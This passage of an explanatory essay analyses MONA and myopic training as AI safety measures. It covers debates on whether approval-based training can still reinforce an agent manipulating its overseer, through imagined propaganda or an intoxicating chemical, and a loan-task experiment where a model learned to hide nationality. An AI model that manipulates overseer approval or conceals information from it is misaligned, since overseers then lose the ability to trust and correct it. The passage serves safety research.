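If the overseer in the three-state corridor with γ = 0.9 gives approval of 0.9 for stepping forward from s2 and 1 for stepping forward from s3, the equivalent rewards are 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 at s2 and 1 at s3. These are the corridor's original rewards. An agent trained one step at a time on the approvals M therefore has the same best behaviour as one trained far-sightedly on the rewards R. If planning ahead helps the second agent find the right action, it can also help the first predict what the overseer will approve.

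Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training was not especially likely to produce myopic thinking, but defended it for another reason. He argued that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one, because the agent searches for whatever earns the most reward. A small error in approval is less likely to do this, since the overseer would have to approve each step of the plan. His example was a boat in a racing game that learned to go round in circles, which a person judging its actions would not have approved.

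Ngo replied that an overseer must predict where an agent's actions lead in order to train it to be capable, and that these predictions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. If the imagined propaganda persuades the overseer, they give the first paragraph more approval, and training reinforces the whole plan.

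David Lindner, another MONA co-author, answered this argument in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan. He accepted that a manipulative plan could be optimal under MONA but thought training was much less likely to find it, because the example starts with an agent that is already planning to manipulate people. Filan then imagined an AI that makes a slightly intoxicating chemical by accident. The overseer predicts that the chemical will make them approve of the AI later, and so approves now. Each small step towards a stronger chemical would then earn more approval, even without an initial plan to manipulate the overseer. Lindner had no answer to this case, but said that it lets the predicted outcome influence the approval.

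The danger is greatest when the overseer can foresee a high reward but not the bad way the agent will get it. Farquhar and colleagues produced a version of this failure in the loan task by basing approval for each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the summaries, although its objective still covered only one step.

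### Other routes to non-myopic behaviour

Selection outside the training objective can also favour far-sighted agents. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test, similar to the prisoner's dilemma, in which one action gives a higher reward now but lowers the reward at the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should take that action every time. But when an outer process kept replacing low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones, some agents learned to give up the immediate gain. The outer process compared scores over many steps, so it favoured agents whose earlier restraint had raised their later rewards. Some agents trained by Q-learning also gave up the immediate gain. Moving agents between environments, so that they did not inherit the effects of their own actions, prevented this behaviour.

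Developers often choose between versions of a system by their long-term results. This could have a similar effect even if the training code has a strict cutoff.

Training on the overseer's approval may itself give a model long-term goals. Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. MONA rewards actions according to how useful the overseer expects them to be in the long term, so Carlsmith's concern plausibly applies. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that if developers give a model a "character", the model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage.

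A short-sighted agent can start a harmful long plan by luck. If the first step of a reward hack happens to give a high immediate reward, the agent takes it for that reward and may then be close enough to the larger one to pursue it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't claim that MONA guarantees safety. A shorter horizon usually makes an agent less capable of long plans, but it doesn't always lower long-term reward. In one of their examples, a one-step agent earns a total of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the second step looks good but leads to a loss on the third.

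### The cost of a built-in limit

A cutoff can remove a large part of what an agent should value. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between −1 and 1, ignoring everything after step 40 can change a state's value by up to 67. Ignoring everything after step 500 can change it by at most 0.7, but a horizon that long offers much less protection.

MONA can recover some of the lost performance. Suppose the overseer scores each action by how well they could continue from the resulting state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if training finds the highest-scoring action, the agent does at least as well as the overseer. It is often easier to judge an idea than to come up with it. Lindner, for example, says he can recognize good research proposals that he would not have thought of.

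But an overseer may not approve of an excellent action that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues' example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, and MONA would probably not have taught it. Filan partly disagrees, because the commentators began to see the point of the move soon afterwards. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

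Overseers' time also costs money. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider the risks limited and prefer better monitoring. A developer who wants more performance can lengthen the cutoff by changing a setting, but that takes a deliberate decision, whereas an undertrained agent's foresight can grow without one.

### Blindness to distant harm

Slow bootstrapping delays learning about distant penalties as much as learning about distant rewards. An undertrained agent may therefore be unable to plan for a distant gain or to avoid a distant disaster.

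Suppose an agent can take a gain of 0.2 now, which leads down a corridor to a loss of 10 fifty steps later, or do nothing and get 0. With γ = 0.99, the loss has a present value of about −6.05, so taking the gain is worth −5.85. With α = 0.1 and estimates that start at zero, the agent still values taking the gain at just under 0.2 after 300 passes. It starts refusing at about pass 390, after collecting 78 in small gains and losing 3,900. Raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 would only bring the first refusal forward to about pass 310.

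The agent takes the harmful path on every pass, so it doesn't lack experience of that path, but it still needs hundreds of passes to learn. If the developer stops training at pass 300 to keep the agent from forming long plans, the agent will keep causing the loss after deployment.

With fixed-horizon TD and H = 40, the agent never learns to avoid the loss, however long it trains, because the cutoff is built into the objective. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* presents a related effect as a benefit, since if an agent ignores far-future events, a mistaken reward for them has no immediate effect on safety. But that agent also ignores a correct penalty for a far-future disaster.

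MONA's approval is meant to fill this gap. An overseer who foresees the loss can give the gain an approval of about −6.05, for a total of about −5.85. The first update then moves the agent's estimate to about −0.59, and the agent stops taking the gain. The overseer doesn't need to estimate the loss accurately, because any approval below −0.2 makes the total negative.

| Training method | When the agent stops taking the gain |
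|---|---|
| One-step TD with a far-sighted objective | After about 390 passes |
| Fixed-horizon TD with H = 40 | Never |
| MONA, if the overseer foresees the loss | After one update |
| MONA, if the overseer does not foresee it | Never |

The weakness in the last row is serious when an action has harmful effects that nobody expects. Ordinary reinforcement learning can learn from such harm if training continues long enough and the reward counts the harm. An overseer could instead wait to see the whole episode before grading each action, an approach Ngo called "semi-myopia". The overseer would then notice the harm, but the agent could again earn approval through a sequence of actions that makes the final result look better than it is.
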